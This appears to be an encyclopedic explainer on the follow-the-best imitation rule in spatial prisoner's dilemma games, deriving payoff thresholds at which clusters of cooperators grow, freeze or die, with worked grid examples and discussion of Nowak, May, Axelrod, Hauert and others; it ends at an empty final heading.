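# Copying the most successful neighbour in spatial games, and when clusters of cooperators persist

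## What is the follow-the-best rule, and what game is it played in?

Spatial games are game theory models in which each player has a fixed place on a grid or network and plays only against its neighbours. Biologists, economists and physicists use them to study how cooperation can last among individuals who would each gain by withholding it. The follow-the-best rule is one of the simplest ways for players to revise their strategies. After every round, each player copies the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned strictly more than the player did. The rule involves no chance or foresight, so the starting pattern and the payoffs determine everything that follows. Counting payoffs along the edge of a group of cooperators is therefore enough to show whether the group will spread, stay the same or vanish.

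### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 as an example. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if both defect, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Axelrod also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, because otherwise two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each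 other.

In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, this logic finishes the cooperators off. Let x be the share of cooperators. A defector's average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by

[xT + (1 − x)P] − [xR + (1 − x)S] = x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S) > 0

Both terms on the right are positive, so defectors earn more than cooperators at every mixture of the two. With Axelrod's numbers, they earn 1 + x more. The standard model of evolution in such a population is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) note in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that this equation leads to full defection in the prisoner's dilemma from any starting mixture.

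In 2002, Hauert sorted the proposed ways to escape this result into three groups: repeated meetings between the same individuals, recognition through traits such as reputation, and spatial extension. Space helps because the calculation above assumes that x describes what every player meets, which is not true on a grid. A cooperator in the middle of a cluster deals only with cooperators, even if they are rare everywhere else.

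### The weak version

Most work on the follow-the-best rule uses a simplified game. The rule depends only on how players rank by score. As Roca and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves that ranking unchanged as long as everyone has the same number of neighbours. Researchers can therefore set P = 0 and R = 1 without changing the outcome. Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 then become T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5.

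T and S remain. Martin Nowak and Robert May, whose 1992 paper started the modern literature on these models, also set S = 0. The result is the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which R = 1, S = P = 0 and only T varies, usually between 1 and 2. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, writes T as b and gives mutual defection a tiny positive payoff that shrinks towards zero, which formally keeps P > S.

Unlike the first two steps, setting S equal to P changes the game. A player facing a defector now gets the same payoff by cooperating as by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts a game with this kind of tie as a dilemma, since defecting never does worse than cooperating and does better against a cooperator. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, describe the weak game as the limiting case between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, S exceeds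 P, so a player does better to cooperate against a defector.

Setting S = 0 makes little difference to the outcome in a well-mixed population. The defectors' lead becomes x(T − 1), which stays positive as long as any cooperators remain but shrinks as they become rarer, so the cooperators' final decline is slow. The change matters more on a grid, where a cooperator with five cooperating and three defecting neighbours earns 5 in the weak game but would earn 3.5 with S = −0.5. The weak game is therefore the mildest prisoner's dilemma, and findings about it tend to favour cooperators.

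### The grid and the payoffs

In the standard model, players fill a square grid, one to a cell. A cell's Moore neighbourhood is the eight cells around it, and its von Neumann neighbourhood is the four cells that share a side with it. Modellers usually let the edges wrap around, so that the leftmost column borders the rightmost and the top row borders the bottom. This makes the grid a torus, or doughnut shape, on which every position is equivalent. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter on building such simulations, describes a grid with real edges, where a cell on a side has five Moore neighbours and a corner cell has three, which limits what those players can earn.

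Each player plays one round with every neighbour and adds up the results. In the weak game, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns n, and a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns nT. Under the Moore neighbourhood, cooperators' totals are therefore whole numbers from 0 to 8, and defectors' totals are the same numbers multiplied by T. A change in T can alter the course of the game only if it moves T across a ratio of two such whole numbers, because a cooperator's total can overtake or fall behind a defector's only at those ratios. Ten of these ratios lie strictly between 1 and 2, from 8/7 to 7/4. All values of T between two consecutive ratios produce the same history from the same starting pattern.

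Some papers also have each player play against itself. Nowak and Sigmund link this self-interaction to Axelrod's computer tournaments, where each strategy also met a copy of itself. A cooperator gains 1 from playing itself and a defector gains nothing, so a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns n + 1, while a defector with n cooperating neighbours still earns nT. This raises every threshold in T. Nowak and Sigmund write that the main results do not depend on self-interaction or on the choice of neighbourhood, which is fair for the broad finding that cooperators can survive. But they place the model's most turbulent behaviour at T between 1.8 and 2, whereas Nowak, leaving self-interaction out, places it between 8/5 and 5/3. The two ranges agree once the extra point is counted, since 8/5 becomes 9/5 and 5/3 becomes 6/3.

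### The rule

Write sᵢ(t) for the strategy of player i at time t and Πᵢ(t) for that player's total payoff, and let m be the neighbour of i with the highest total. In the form given by Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, the rule is then:

sᵢ(t + 1) = sₘ(t) if Πₘ(t) > Πᵢ(t)

sᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ(t) otherwise

In the standard version, all players revise their strategies at once, using the payoffs from the round they have just played. A player whose best neighbour earned the same payoff keeps its strategy.

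Conventions for ties differ. Axelrod's players chose at random among equally successful neighbours, while in *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* a player chooses at random among all the top scorers, including itself, so it can switch without any prospect of improvement. Ties rarely matter in the weak game. A cooperator and a defector can tie on a positive total only if T exactly equals one of the ratios above, and a tie at zero is harmless, because if neither a player nor any of its neighbours earned anything, they are all defectors. Authors can avoid the problem by choosing values of T between the ratios. In a simulation with eight neighbours, Roca and colleagues found that the level of cooperation at T = 1.4 was out of line with the levels at 1.3999 and 1.4001. At T = 1.4, or 7/5, a cooperator with seven cooperating neighbours ties with a defector who has five.

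The rule has several names in the literature. Roca and colleagues call it unconditional imitation, and it is the only deterministic rule among the five they compare. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review, gives "follow the best" as an alternative name, and Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, uses "imitate-the-best". Some authors write "best takes over". *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) uses the similar phrase "imitate the better" for a simplified form of proportional imitation, which belongs to a separate family of rules.

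### One update of one cell

A grid of players who follow this rule is a cellular automaton, meaning a grid of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the present states of nearby cells. With the Moore neighbourhood, in which each player has eight neighbours, a player's next state depends on 25 cells. The player compares its own total with those of its eight neighbours, and each neighbour's total depends on that neighbour's own neighbours, so the cells involved fill a 5 × 5 square. With four neighbours, they form a diamond of 13 cells.

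Take the following square, with C for a cooperator and D for a defector. The player to update is the cooperator in the centre.

```
C C C C C
C C C C C
C C C C C
C C C D D
C C C C D
```

Set T = 1.5 and leave out self-interaction. The centre player has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 7. The defector diagonally below it to the right has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6 × 1.5 = 9. Counting in the same way for the other seven neighbours gives the totals for the inner 3 × 3 block:

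```
8 8 8
8 7 6
8 7 9
```

The defector has the highest total, 9, so the centre player defects in the next round. Seven of the centre player's eight neighbours cooperate and average about 7.6, more than the centre player earned, but this doesn't affect the result because only the top earner counts.

With T lowered to 1.3, the defector earns 7.8, the best cooperators still earn 8, and the centre player keeps cooperating. If the defector at the right-hand end of the fourth row were a cooperator instead, the centre player would defect. That cell is two columns from the centre and does not touch it, but it touches the other defector in its row, whose total would rise to 7 × 1.3 = 9.1.

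The square of 25 cells applies when players copy from the same neighbours they play against, but the two groups can differ. Aydogmus, who uses four neighbours for both playing and copying, writes that Nowak and May mixed the four-cell and eight-cell neighbourhoods. Nowak and Sigmund describe the two neighbourhoods as alternative settings of the 1992 model. Their account is more reliable because Nowak helped design the model.

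### From Axelrod's territories to Nowak and May

The copying rule is older than the 1992 paper. In chapter 8 of his 1984 book, Axelrod placed players on a grid with four neighbours each. Each player's score was its average result against those four, and it switched to the strategy of its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had scored higher. Axelrod interpreted this as either players imitating a successful neighbour or the neighbour's offspring taking over the cell. The mathematics is the same for both, and biologists tend to prefer the second interpretation.

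Axelrod's players, however, met repeatedly and could remember. Their strategies were programs that contestants had submitted to his computer tournament, where they played the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. He gave each of 63 strategies four cells on a wrapped grid of 14 by 18 and ran the process from ten random layouts. Each run stopped after 11 to 24 generations, and by then every strategy that was ever the first to defect had disappeared. The most common survivor was Nydegger, a program that had finished only 31st in the tournament. It held forty cells on average, against seventeen for the tournament's winner, Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. Nydegger scored exceptionally well against five particular opponents. Axelrod concluded that under this kind of copying, an occasional outstanding success spreads a strategy more than a good average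 does. The same effect explains why the centre player in the worked example switched.

In another run Axelrod put a single player who always defects into a population of Tit for Tat players. The payoffs were T = 56, R = 29, P = 6 and S = 0, and each round had a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. The defector's expected score was 59 points in each game with a neighbour, while a Tit for Tat player's was 43.5 in a game with another Tit for Tat player. Defection spread outwards in a snowflake pattern and left islands of cooperators.

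Axelrod valued fixed territories mainly because they keep the same players in contact, so that a defector cannot escape retaliation. But at those odds the average game lasted only 1.5 rounds, which left little room for retaliation, and Nowak and Sigmund remark that one could have guessed from the surviving islands that repetition was unnecessary. Nowak and May tested this by cutting the game to a single round with each neighbour per generation. Their players have no memory and cannot retaliate. Each one cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them until it copies someone else. Cooperators still survived for many values of T, but a lone cooperator among defectors disappears at the first update, because it earns nothing from its neighbours while each of them earns at least T.

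## When does a cluster of cooperators grow, freeze or die?

A lone cooperator always dies, but neighbouring cooperators earn points from one another, and a large enough group can outscore the defectors around it. Comparing the payoffs of a cluster's members with those of the players just outside it shows whether a cluster with a simple shape will grow, freeze or die.

The setting here is the weak prisoner's dilemma with the Moore neighbourhood, no self-interaction and synchronous updating. Players can only copy a strategy that a neighbour uses, so strategies can change only where cooperators and defectors touch.

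### A straight front

The simplest place where they touch is a straight front, a flat boundary between a region of cooperators and a region of defectors. If the cooperators fill the upper half of a large grid, the totals on either side of the front are:

```
8    8    8    8    8     cooperators, one row back
5    5    5    5    5     cooperators at the edge
3T   3T   3T   3T   3T    defectors at the edge
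0    0    0    0    0     defectors, one row back
```

A cooperator at the edge has five cooperating neighbours, two beside it and three behind it, and earns 5. A defector at the edge touches three cooperators and earns 3T. One row back, cooperators have only cooperating neighbours and earn 8, while defectors have only defecting neighbours and earn 0.

An edge defector earns 3T and touches cooperators who earn 5, so it switches to cooperation if 3T is less than 5, that is, if T is below 5/3. The cooperators then advance one row per round. An edge cooperator touches defectors who earn 3T, but it also touches cooperators in the row behind who earn 8, so it switches to defection only if T is above 8/3. Between 5/3 and 8/3 the edge does not move. At T = 1.7, for example, an edge defector earns 5.1 and an edge cooperator earns 5, but the cooperator does not copy the defector because a neighbour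 in the row behind earns 8.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007), a long review of the field, gives the same two thresholds, along with the values for models with self-interaction, 2 and 3. The upper threshold lies outside the range that most studies use. Axelrod's extra requirement that R exceed the average of T and S keeps T below 2 when S = 0, and at those values a straight front of cooperators never retreats.

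The size of the payoff gap does not affect the speed of the front. Edge cooperators lead edge defectors by 1.7 points at T = 1.1 and by 0.02 at T = 1.66, but the front moves one row per round in both cases because only the ranking matters. Segovia-Martin treats the gap, 5 − 3T, as the speed at which a cluster's edge advances, and links the many unfinished clusters near T = 5/3 to the shrinking gap. That interpretation does not fit a deterministic rule. The amount of a cluster's edge that can advance does change as T rises towards 5/3, and small clusters show where the losses begin.

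### Clusters of four and six

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) reports that groups of three or fewer cooperators always die in simulations of the full prisoner's dilemma with the same grid and nearly the same rule. A connected group of three dies because no member earns more than 2, while each member is next to a defector that touches at least two of the group and so earns at least 2T.

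Four cooperators in a square can do better. These are the totals for a 2×2 block and the defectors that touch it:

```
T    2T   2T   T
2T   3    3    2T
2T   3    3    2T
T    2T   2T   T
```

In a 2×2 block, each cooperator touches the other three and earns 3. The best-placed defectors touch two cooperators and earn 2T. If T is below 3/2, the cooperators earn more than any surrounding defector, and all twelve surrounding defectors become cooperators. The block grows to 4×4 after one round and 6×6 after two. If T is above 3/2, every cooperator has a defecting neighbour that earned more than 3, while its cooperating neighbours earned only 3, so all four defect at the next update. A 2×2 block has no frozen state, because all four cooperators earn the same and are equally exposed to defectors.

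Adding two cooperators to make a 2×3 rectangle raises the threshold to 5/3. The two cooperators in the middle column each touch all five others and earn 5, while the four at the corners each earn 3. The highest-earning defectors, opposite the middle of each long side, each earn 3T. If T is below 5/3, every member of the cluster touches a cooperator who earned more than any defector nearby, so all six keep cooperating.

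How much the rectangle grows still depends on whether T is above or below 3/2. Below 3/2, all fourteen surrounding defectors become cooperators, and the rectangle becomes 4×5. Between 3/2 and 5/3, only the six defectors along its long sides switch, because only they touch a middle cooperator. The defectors at the short ends touch only corner cooperators, who earned 3, less than the 2T earned by neighbouring defectors. The rectangle becomes 4×3, which has interior cells and continues to grow.

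When T is above 5/3, all six cooperators die at once, and so do the cooperators in a two-cell-wide strip of any length. This is because none of them earns more than 5, and each touches a defector that earns 3T.

### The 3×3 block

A 3×3 block is the smallest square with a cooperator that touches no defectors. The totals, including the ring of sixteen defectors around it, are:

```
T    2T   3T   2T   T
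2T   3    5    3    2T
3T   5    8    5    3T
2T   3    5    3    2T
T    2T   3T   2T   T
```

The central cooperator earns 8, the one in the middle of each side earns 5, and each corner cooperator earns 3. The best-placed defectors earn 3T, and every defector outside the ring earns nothing.

Below T = 3/2 the block grows on all sides, from 3×3 to 5×5 in one round. Between 3/2 and 5/3 it grows only along its sides. Twelve of the sixteen defectors in the surrounding ring touch a cooperator who earned 5, which is more than 3T, the most any defector earned, so they switch. The four at the outer corners touch one cooperator, who earned 3, and two defectors, who each earned 2T. Since 2T is more than 3, these four keep defecting, and the block goes from 9 cells to 21. At the next update the four missing corners fill in and the sides move out again, bringing the total to 37 cells. If T is also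 above 8/5, defectors can gain ground at certain corners when clusters meet, which produces patterns that never settle.

When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block is a frozen cluster, one that neither grows nor shrinks. Every defector that touches a side cooperator, who earned 5, either earned 3T, which is now more than 5, or stands next to a defector who did. The four defectors at the outer corners each touch one cooperator, who earned 3, and two defectors who earned 2T, which is more than 3. So none of the surrounding defectors switches. The eight outer cooperators don't switch either, because they all touch the central one, whose 8 points are more than any defector earned. Above 8/3, a defector earning 3T earns more than the central cooperator. The eight outer cooperators all defect at the next update, and the central one, now alone, defects at the update after that.

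| Cluster | T below 3/2 | 3/2 to 5/3 | 5/3 to 8/3 | Above 8/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cooperator | Dies | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| 2×2 | Grows to 4×4 | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| 2×3 | Grows to 4×5 | Grows to 4×3 | Dies | Dies |
| 3×3 | Grows to 5×5 | Grows to 21 cells | Frozen | Dies in two rounds |

Each entry assumes that the cluster is alone among defectors and that T is not exactly at a threshold, where ties decide the outcome.

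### Why the cluster needs an inside

A cluster can stay frozen even when the cooperators on its boundary earn less than neighbouring defectors. At T = 2, a corner cooperator of the 3×3 block earns 3 and a side cooperator earns 5, while the defectors next to them earn up to 6. These cooperators don't switch under the follow-the-best rule, because they copy only the top earner around them, which is the cooperator in the middle. If they compared themselves with a randomly chosen neighbour instead, some would soon defect. A cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperate earns 8, and a defector needs 8/T cooperating neighbours to match that. This is four at T = 2, but a defector along the flat side of a rectangle has at most three.

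An interior cooperator protects only the cells next to it, so every boundary cooperator must touch a high-scoring interior one. Rectangles with both sides at least three cells long meet this requirement, as Szabó and Fáth note, but a strip two cells wide does not. Larger blocks grow and freeze at the same values of T as a 3×3 block. Even in a 30×30 block, the corners earn 3, the sides 5 and the interior 8, and the defectors beside it earn at most 3T.

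The effect of a gap in a cluster's edge depends on where the gap is. Suppose T = 1.7 and a 5×5 block of cooperators lacks its four corner cells. The defector in each missing corner earns 5.1, but it touches a cooperator that earns 7 from its seven cooperating neighbours. The defector switches to cooperation, so the block becomes a complete square at the next update and then freezes.

A 3×3 block of cooperators dies in two rounds if a defector replaces the cooperator in the middle of one side. That defector has five cooperating neighbours and earns 8.5, while the central cooperator, which now has one defecting neighbour, earns 7. All five of the defector's cooperating neighbours switch to defection, including the central one, and the remaining row of three dies in the next round. Hauert makes the more general point on EvoLudo, his site of interactive simulations, that clusters can expand along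 straight boundaries but are vulnerable along rugged ones.

Segovia-Martin found that every cooperator cluster that survived to the end of simulations with T above 5/3 was a full rectangle at least three cells wide, and writes that at T of about 1.67 any other cluster vanishes in the next time step. The counts predict the simulation result, but the claim about other clusters is too strong, because some imperfect clusters, such as the 5×5 block without corners, turn into rectangles before they freeze.

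Cooperators outside a cluster can also destroy it. A defector beside a frozen block normally has three cooperating neighbours. With one stray cooperator on its other side, the defector has four and earns 4T, which is still less than 8 when T is below 2. With two strays it has five, and 5T is more than 8 when T is above 8/5. The three cooperators it touches in the block then defect, leaving a 2×3 rectangle, which dies at the next update if T is above 5/3. The strays die too, because they touch the same defector, but they need to last only one round to cause this.

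Segovia-Martin gives this effect as one reason rectangles become rarer as T rises towards 2, even though an isolated rectangle remains stable throughout that range. Kitts and colleagues similarly found in simulations that a block of at least 3×3 was always stable at the payoffs they studied, provided it had no defectors inside and no "satellite" cooperators near its edge.

### Other payoffs

The counting works in the same way when S and P are not zero. A cooperator at a straight front has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours and earns 5R + 3S. The defector opposite has three cooperating and five defecting neighbours and earns 3T + 5P. Cooperators therefore advance when

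5R + 3S > 3T + 5P

an inequality that Nowak and Sigmund state for a front of this kind. With R = 1 and P = 0 it becomes

T < S + 5/3

In a prisoner's dilemma T is greater than 1, so a straight front can advance only if S is above −2/3. The payoffs that let cooperators spread form a small triangle, with S between −2/3 and 0 and T between 1 and S + 5/3. The limit on T is highest in the weak prisoner's dilemma, where S = 0 and T can go as high as 5/3. With S = −0.5 the limit is only 7/6.

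Defectors advance across a straight front when 3T + 5P exceeds 8R, or T > 8/3 after the same rescaling. The sucker's payoff, S, does not appear in this condition because the cooperators whose score keeps the edge from switching are in the row behind it and never meet a defector. Lowering S therefore makes it harder for cooperators to spread but does not help defectors invade a cluster that already has interior cooperators.

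An isolated 3×3 block of cooperators stops growing once T reaches S + 5/3, but it does not die until T reaches 8/3. The online tutorial *2×2 games* (Hauert, 2003) treats the first threshold as the limit for survival. It says that clusters of cooperators can survive roughly as long as T < S + 5/3, and that otherwise the population quickly becomes all defectors.

Kitts and colleagues separate the two parts of the dilemma in a way that makes the role of each payoff plain. They call T − R greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S fear, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Write G for greed, F for fear and V for R − P, the value of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The counts then give:

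| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| A 2×2 block grows | 2G + 5F < V |
| A straight front of cooperators advances | 3G + 3F < 2V |
| A straight front of cooperators retreats | 3G > 5V |

The coefficient of F is the number of defectors that the relevant cooperator faces. Each member of a 2×2 block faces five, an edge cooperator at a straight front faces three, and an interior cooperator faces none. Fear is a serious obstacle for small, exposed groups of cooperators but stops mattering inside established clusters.

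Simulations by Kitts and colleagues support this. They fixed V at 8, varied greed and fear from 0 to 8 in fifty steps each, and ran the model 1,000 times from random starting patterns for every combination. At V = 8, the limit in the table for an advancing front is G + F = 16/3, or about 5.33. When 90% of players cooperated at the start, final cooperation dropped most along a diagonal across the combinations of greed and fear, where cooperators and defectors on a smooth frontier earn the same.

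There were also smaller drops at greed levels of about 1.14 and 4.8, which are T = 8/7 and T = 8/5 after rescaling. At these values, a defector with seven or five cooperating neighbours, respectively, earns exactly 8, the same as a cooperator with no defecting neighbours. These drops did not depend on fear, because fear affects a cooperator's payoff only when it has defecting neighbours.

The gap between the conditions for advance and retreat makes the effects of some payoff changes hard to reverse. In one run, Kitts and colleagues set greed at 3.4 and fear at 2.0, for a sum of 5.4, and let the population settle into small islands of cooperators. They then lowered fear to 1.9, bringing the sum to 5.3, just under the limit, and cooperation spread across the grid. When they raised fear back to 2.0, cooperation stopped spreading but did not collapse. As the table shows, with V = 8 a straight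 front retreats only if greed is above 13.3, far from any value they tried.

Raising greed from 4 to 6 had the opposite lasting effect. It destroyed many clusters, and lowering greed to 4 again did not bring them back, because the rule can only spread cooperation from surviving cooperators.

### The donation game

A donation game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Two cooperators each get b − c, a cooperator facing a defector gets −c, the defector gets b, and two defectors get nothing. Biologists often use this game to model helping, and in it all the thresholds depend only on the ratio b/c.

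At a straight front every cooperator pays for eight gifts, one to each neighbour. An edge cooperator receives five gifts in return, and the defector opposite receives three without paying anything. Cooperators advance when

5b − 8c > 3b

which simplifies to b/c > 4. The benefit of a gift has to be more than four times its cost, because the cooperator's eight payments buy it only two more gifts than the defector gets for free.

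For a cluster to hold its ground, an interior cooperator has to earn more than that defector:

8b − 8c > 3b

This gives b/c > 8/5 = 1.6. Isolated blocks of at least 3×3 are frozen when b/c is between 1.6 and 4, and shrink when it is below 1.6. A 2×2 block needs a much higher ratio to grow. Its members receive three gifts each while the most successful defector receives two, so the block grows only if b/c is above 8, and otherwise it dies.

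A benefit twice the cost is therefore enough to preserve a large block of cooperators, but not enough for it to grow.

### The fundamental cluster

Counting payoffs for one isolated shape takes a few minutes, but a grid with thousands of players and a random starting pattern needs a simulation. In 2001 Hauert proposed predicting the behaviour of the whole system from its fundamental cluster, the smallest cluster whose fate decides that of the system. If this cluster can grow among its opponents, its strategy should spread. Otherwise the strategy should remain rare or disappear.

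On a grid with eight neighbours, the 3×3 block is the natural cluster to test for growth. A smaller square has no interior, and a larger rectangle has no payoffs that the 3×3 block lacks. In the weak game with T between 3/2 and 5/3, a 2×2 block dies while a 3×3 block grows, so testing the 2×2 block would give the wrong answer. On a grid with four neighbours, growth starts from the corners of a cluster, so a 2×2 block is large enough for the test.

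*Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) tests this idea with simulations on a 51×51 grid, varying both S and T from −5 to 5 and starting each run with either 20% or 80% cooperators. With 20%, the border between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting populations lay roughly along the line T = S + 5/3, as the growth of a 3×3 block predicts. With 80%, the line was mostly hidden because frozen blocks readily formed in the first few rounds, and cooperation persisted at payoffs where no block could grow. The growth condition is thus a good guide when cooperators begin as a minority, but it understates their chances when they begin as a large majority.

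These simulations give weaker support for the prisoner's dilemma than for other games. Hauert sampled S and T in steps of 0.2, so only three combinations fall inside the triangle where cooperators can spread in a true prisoner's dilemma. Each run lasted 48 rounds, and Hauert acknowledges that populations near a border can take much longer to settle. *Evolutionary game theory*, the review by Roca and colleagues, calls Hauert's survey inconclusive. Kitts and colleagues used a much finer grid of payoffs, which gives better evidence that the main border follows the count for a straight front.

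### Do Axelrod's payoffs allow a frozen block?

Hauert's claim about frozen blocks conflicts with the counts above. The paper gives T < 2 as the range in which isolated 3×3 blocks are stable when they cannot grow. Hauert concludes that two common sets of payoffs, Axelrod's (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and a variant with T = 4, lie outside the region where such blocks are stable, so the grid ends up full of defectors.

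The original payoffs make this easy to check. With Axelrod's numbers, the totals for an isolated 3×3 block are:

| Player | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Central cooperator | 8 × 3 | 24 |
| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 × 3 + 3 × 0 | 15 |
| Cooperator at a corner | 3 × 3 + 5 × 0 | 9 |
| Best defector outside | 3 × 5 + 5 × 1 | 20 |

The best defector earns more than the cooperators it touches, so the block cannot grow. But every outer cooperator touches the central one, which earned 24 against the defector's 20, so none of them defects and the block is frozen. It is also frozen with T = 4, where the best defector earns only 17. That case contradicts Hauert's limit of 2, since T = 4 becomes 1.5 after rescaling.

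An isolated block is therefore stable up to T = 8/3 for any S, and both sets of payoffs fall inside that range. Hauert states the limit of 2 without deriving it. That limit is correct on a grid where each player has four neighbours, because an interior cooperator earns 4 and a defector on a diagonal boundary earns 2T, so it may come from that case.

With eight neighbours, 2 is the value at which a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns as much as an interior cooperator. This threshold matters only when another cooperator is near the block. With Axelrod's payoffs, a single stray cooperator next to the highest-earning defector raises that defector's total to 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 24, the same as the central cooperator's. The outer cooperators beside that defector then have a cooperator and a defector tied as their best neighbour, so the tie-breaking rule decides whether the block survives.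 With T = 4 the same defector would earn only 20, and the block would be safe.

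## Why do some temptation values produce patterns that never settle?

Unlike a lone cooperator, a lone defector always spreads at first, because a defector earns most when none of its neighbours defects. Once it has spread, it has defecting neighbours and earns less. Depending on T, the defectors may then fall back, stop or keep expanding. When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, defectors spread in some places while cooperators spread in others, and the pattern can keep changing for thousands of rounds or, on larger grids, far longer.

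### One defector among cooperators

Take the weak prisoner's dilemma again, with the Moore neighbourhood, no self-interaction and synchronous updating. The lone defector has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8T. Its neighbours earn 7 each, and the cooperators beyond them earn 8. Since T is above 1, all eight neighbours copy the defector, and it becomes a 3×3 block. The totals for that block and the sixteen cooperators around it are:

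```
7    6    5    6    7
6    5T   3T   5T   6
5    3T   0    3T   5
6    5T   3T   5T   6
7    6    5    6    7
```

Cooperators further out earn 8. The central defector touches only defectors, so it cannot change. A corner defector earns 5T and touches a cooperator that earns 7, so it returns to cooperation if 5T is less than 7. A defector in the middle of a side earns 3T, but it touches corner defectors that earn 5T and cooperators that earn at most 6, so it returns to cooperation if 5T is less than 6. Each of the sixteen surrounding cooperators touches a corner defector and a cooperator that earns 8, so it defects only if 5T is more than 8.

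| T | Next step for the 3×3 block | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6/5 | All eight outer defectors return to cooperation | Alternates between one and nine defectors |
| 6/5 to 7/5 | The four corners return, leaving a cross of five | Repeats one, nine and five defectors |
| 7/5 to 8/5 | Nobody switches | Stays at nine defectors |
| Above 8/5 | All sixteen surrounding cooperators defect | Grows to 25 defectors and beyond |

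The cross lasts one round because each of its arms earns 5T, less than the 7 earned by cooperators next to it. The arms switch to cooperation, and the central defector is alone again.

Nowak derives these sequences in his book. Wiederien and Udwadia found the same cycles of two, three and one rounds in *Global Patterns from Local Interactions*, where they ran simulations on wrapped grids with sides of 19 to 59 cells. Grid size made no difference for temptation values below 8/5, because a single defector then affects only its immediate neighbours.

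### Corners and straight sides

When T is above 8/5, the defectors form a 5×5 block. A defector at the corner of a square block touches five cooperators however large the block is, so it earns 5T. This is more than 8, the most any cooperator can earn, so every cooperator next to the corner switches to defecting. Along the sides, as at any straight front, cooperators advance as long as T is below 5/3.

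When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, defectors win at corners and cooperators win along straight sides. Nowak calls this the corner-and-line condition. At T = 1.65, for example, a corner defector earns 8.25, while a side defector earns 4.95, just less than the 5 that the cooperators opposite earn.

The next few rounds show how the two advances interfere with each other. Each corner of the 5×5 block converts five cooperators, and the middle defector on each side switches to cooperation. The defectors next to the corners stay as they are because the corner earned more than any cooperator. The result is 41 defectors in a 7×7 outline with a notch in each side:

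```
D D D C D D D
D D D C D D D
D D D D D D D
C C D D D C C
D D D D D D D
D D D C D D D
D D D C D D D
```

The defectors at the mouth of each notch now have five cooperating neighbours, as many as a corner defector has. They convert the cooperators in the notches and those just outside the sides, while the true corners keep advancing, and the block becomes a solid 9×9 square. Its longer sides then retreat in the same way. The advancing corners keep creating new straight sides, which cooperators push back, and this creates new corners for defectors.

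When T is above 5/3, the cooperators can no longer push back the sides, so the pattern soon freezes. On a 29×29 grid, Wiederien and Udwadia found that the descendants of one defector reached a fixed pattern after 14 rounds, both for T between 5/3 and 7/4 and for T between 7/4 and 2. Defectors made up 87% of the grid in the lower range but only 30% in the upper one, where they spread outwards in the shape of an X.

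If players also interact with themselves, each cooperator gains an extra point, which moves the window to between 9/5 and 2, the range in Nowak and May's 1992 paper. Nowak's book gives the window without self-interaction, 8/5 to 5/3, but its explanation compares 5T with 9 and 3T with 6, which are the totals with self-interaction.

Inside their windows, the versions with and without self-interaction differ in only two payoff comparisons between a cooperator and a defector. With self-interaction, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns more than a defector with two, and a cooperator with one earns more than a defector with one. Without it, the defector earns more in both cases. This matters most for very small clusters. A 2×2 block of cooperators grows in the window with self-interaction but dies in the window without it.

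### Fractals, kaleidoscopes and walkers

If a single defector starts in a very large field of cooperators and T is in the window, the defectors' outline is a square whenever the number of rounds is a power of two. Between those rounds the sides break up and cooperators move in, forming clusters that travel, collide and split inside the growing shape. Nowak calls this pattern a dynamic fractal because similar structures recur as it grows.

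On a finite grid the pattern reaches the edges or, on a torus, meets itself. It then turns into what Nowak and May called an evolutionary kaleidoscope, a long series of symmetrical pictures that look like carpets or rose windows. The symmetry lasts because the rule treats every direction alike and involves no chance. Hauert shows that this also happens with the von Neumann neighbourhood. An uneven starting pattern, random copying or one-at-a-time updating would destroy the symmetry. In *Necessity and Chance*, a published version of a 1994 lecture, May writes that the kaleidoscopes have no direct biological significance. The corner-and-line condition does not depend on symmetry, and it produces similar turbulence from irregular starts.

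Cooperators can also invade a world of defectors. Nowak describes a "walker", a cluster of ten cooperators that moves through a region of defectors when T is between 3/2 and 5/3. Its projecting "leg" changes sides every other round, so it seems to walk on two legs. Nowak and Sigmund compare such clusters to gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton.

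A single walker does not convert the defectors it passes. But when two walkers collide, the cooperators can form a cluster that expands in every direction, which Nowak calls a "big bang" of cooperation. A 3×3 block or a 2×3 rectangle can start the same expansion on its own. If T is above 8/5, the expansion develops a fractal-like pattern, because defectors win at corners that form along the cooperators' boundary.

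### The steady share of cooperators

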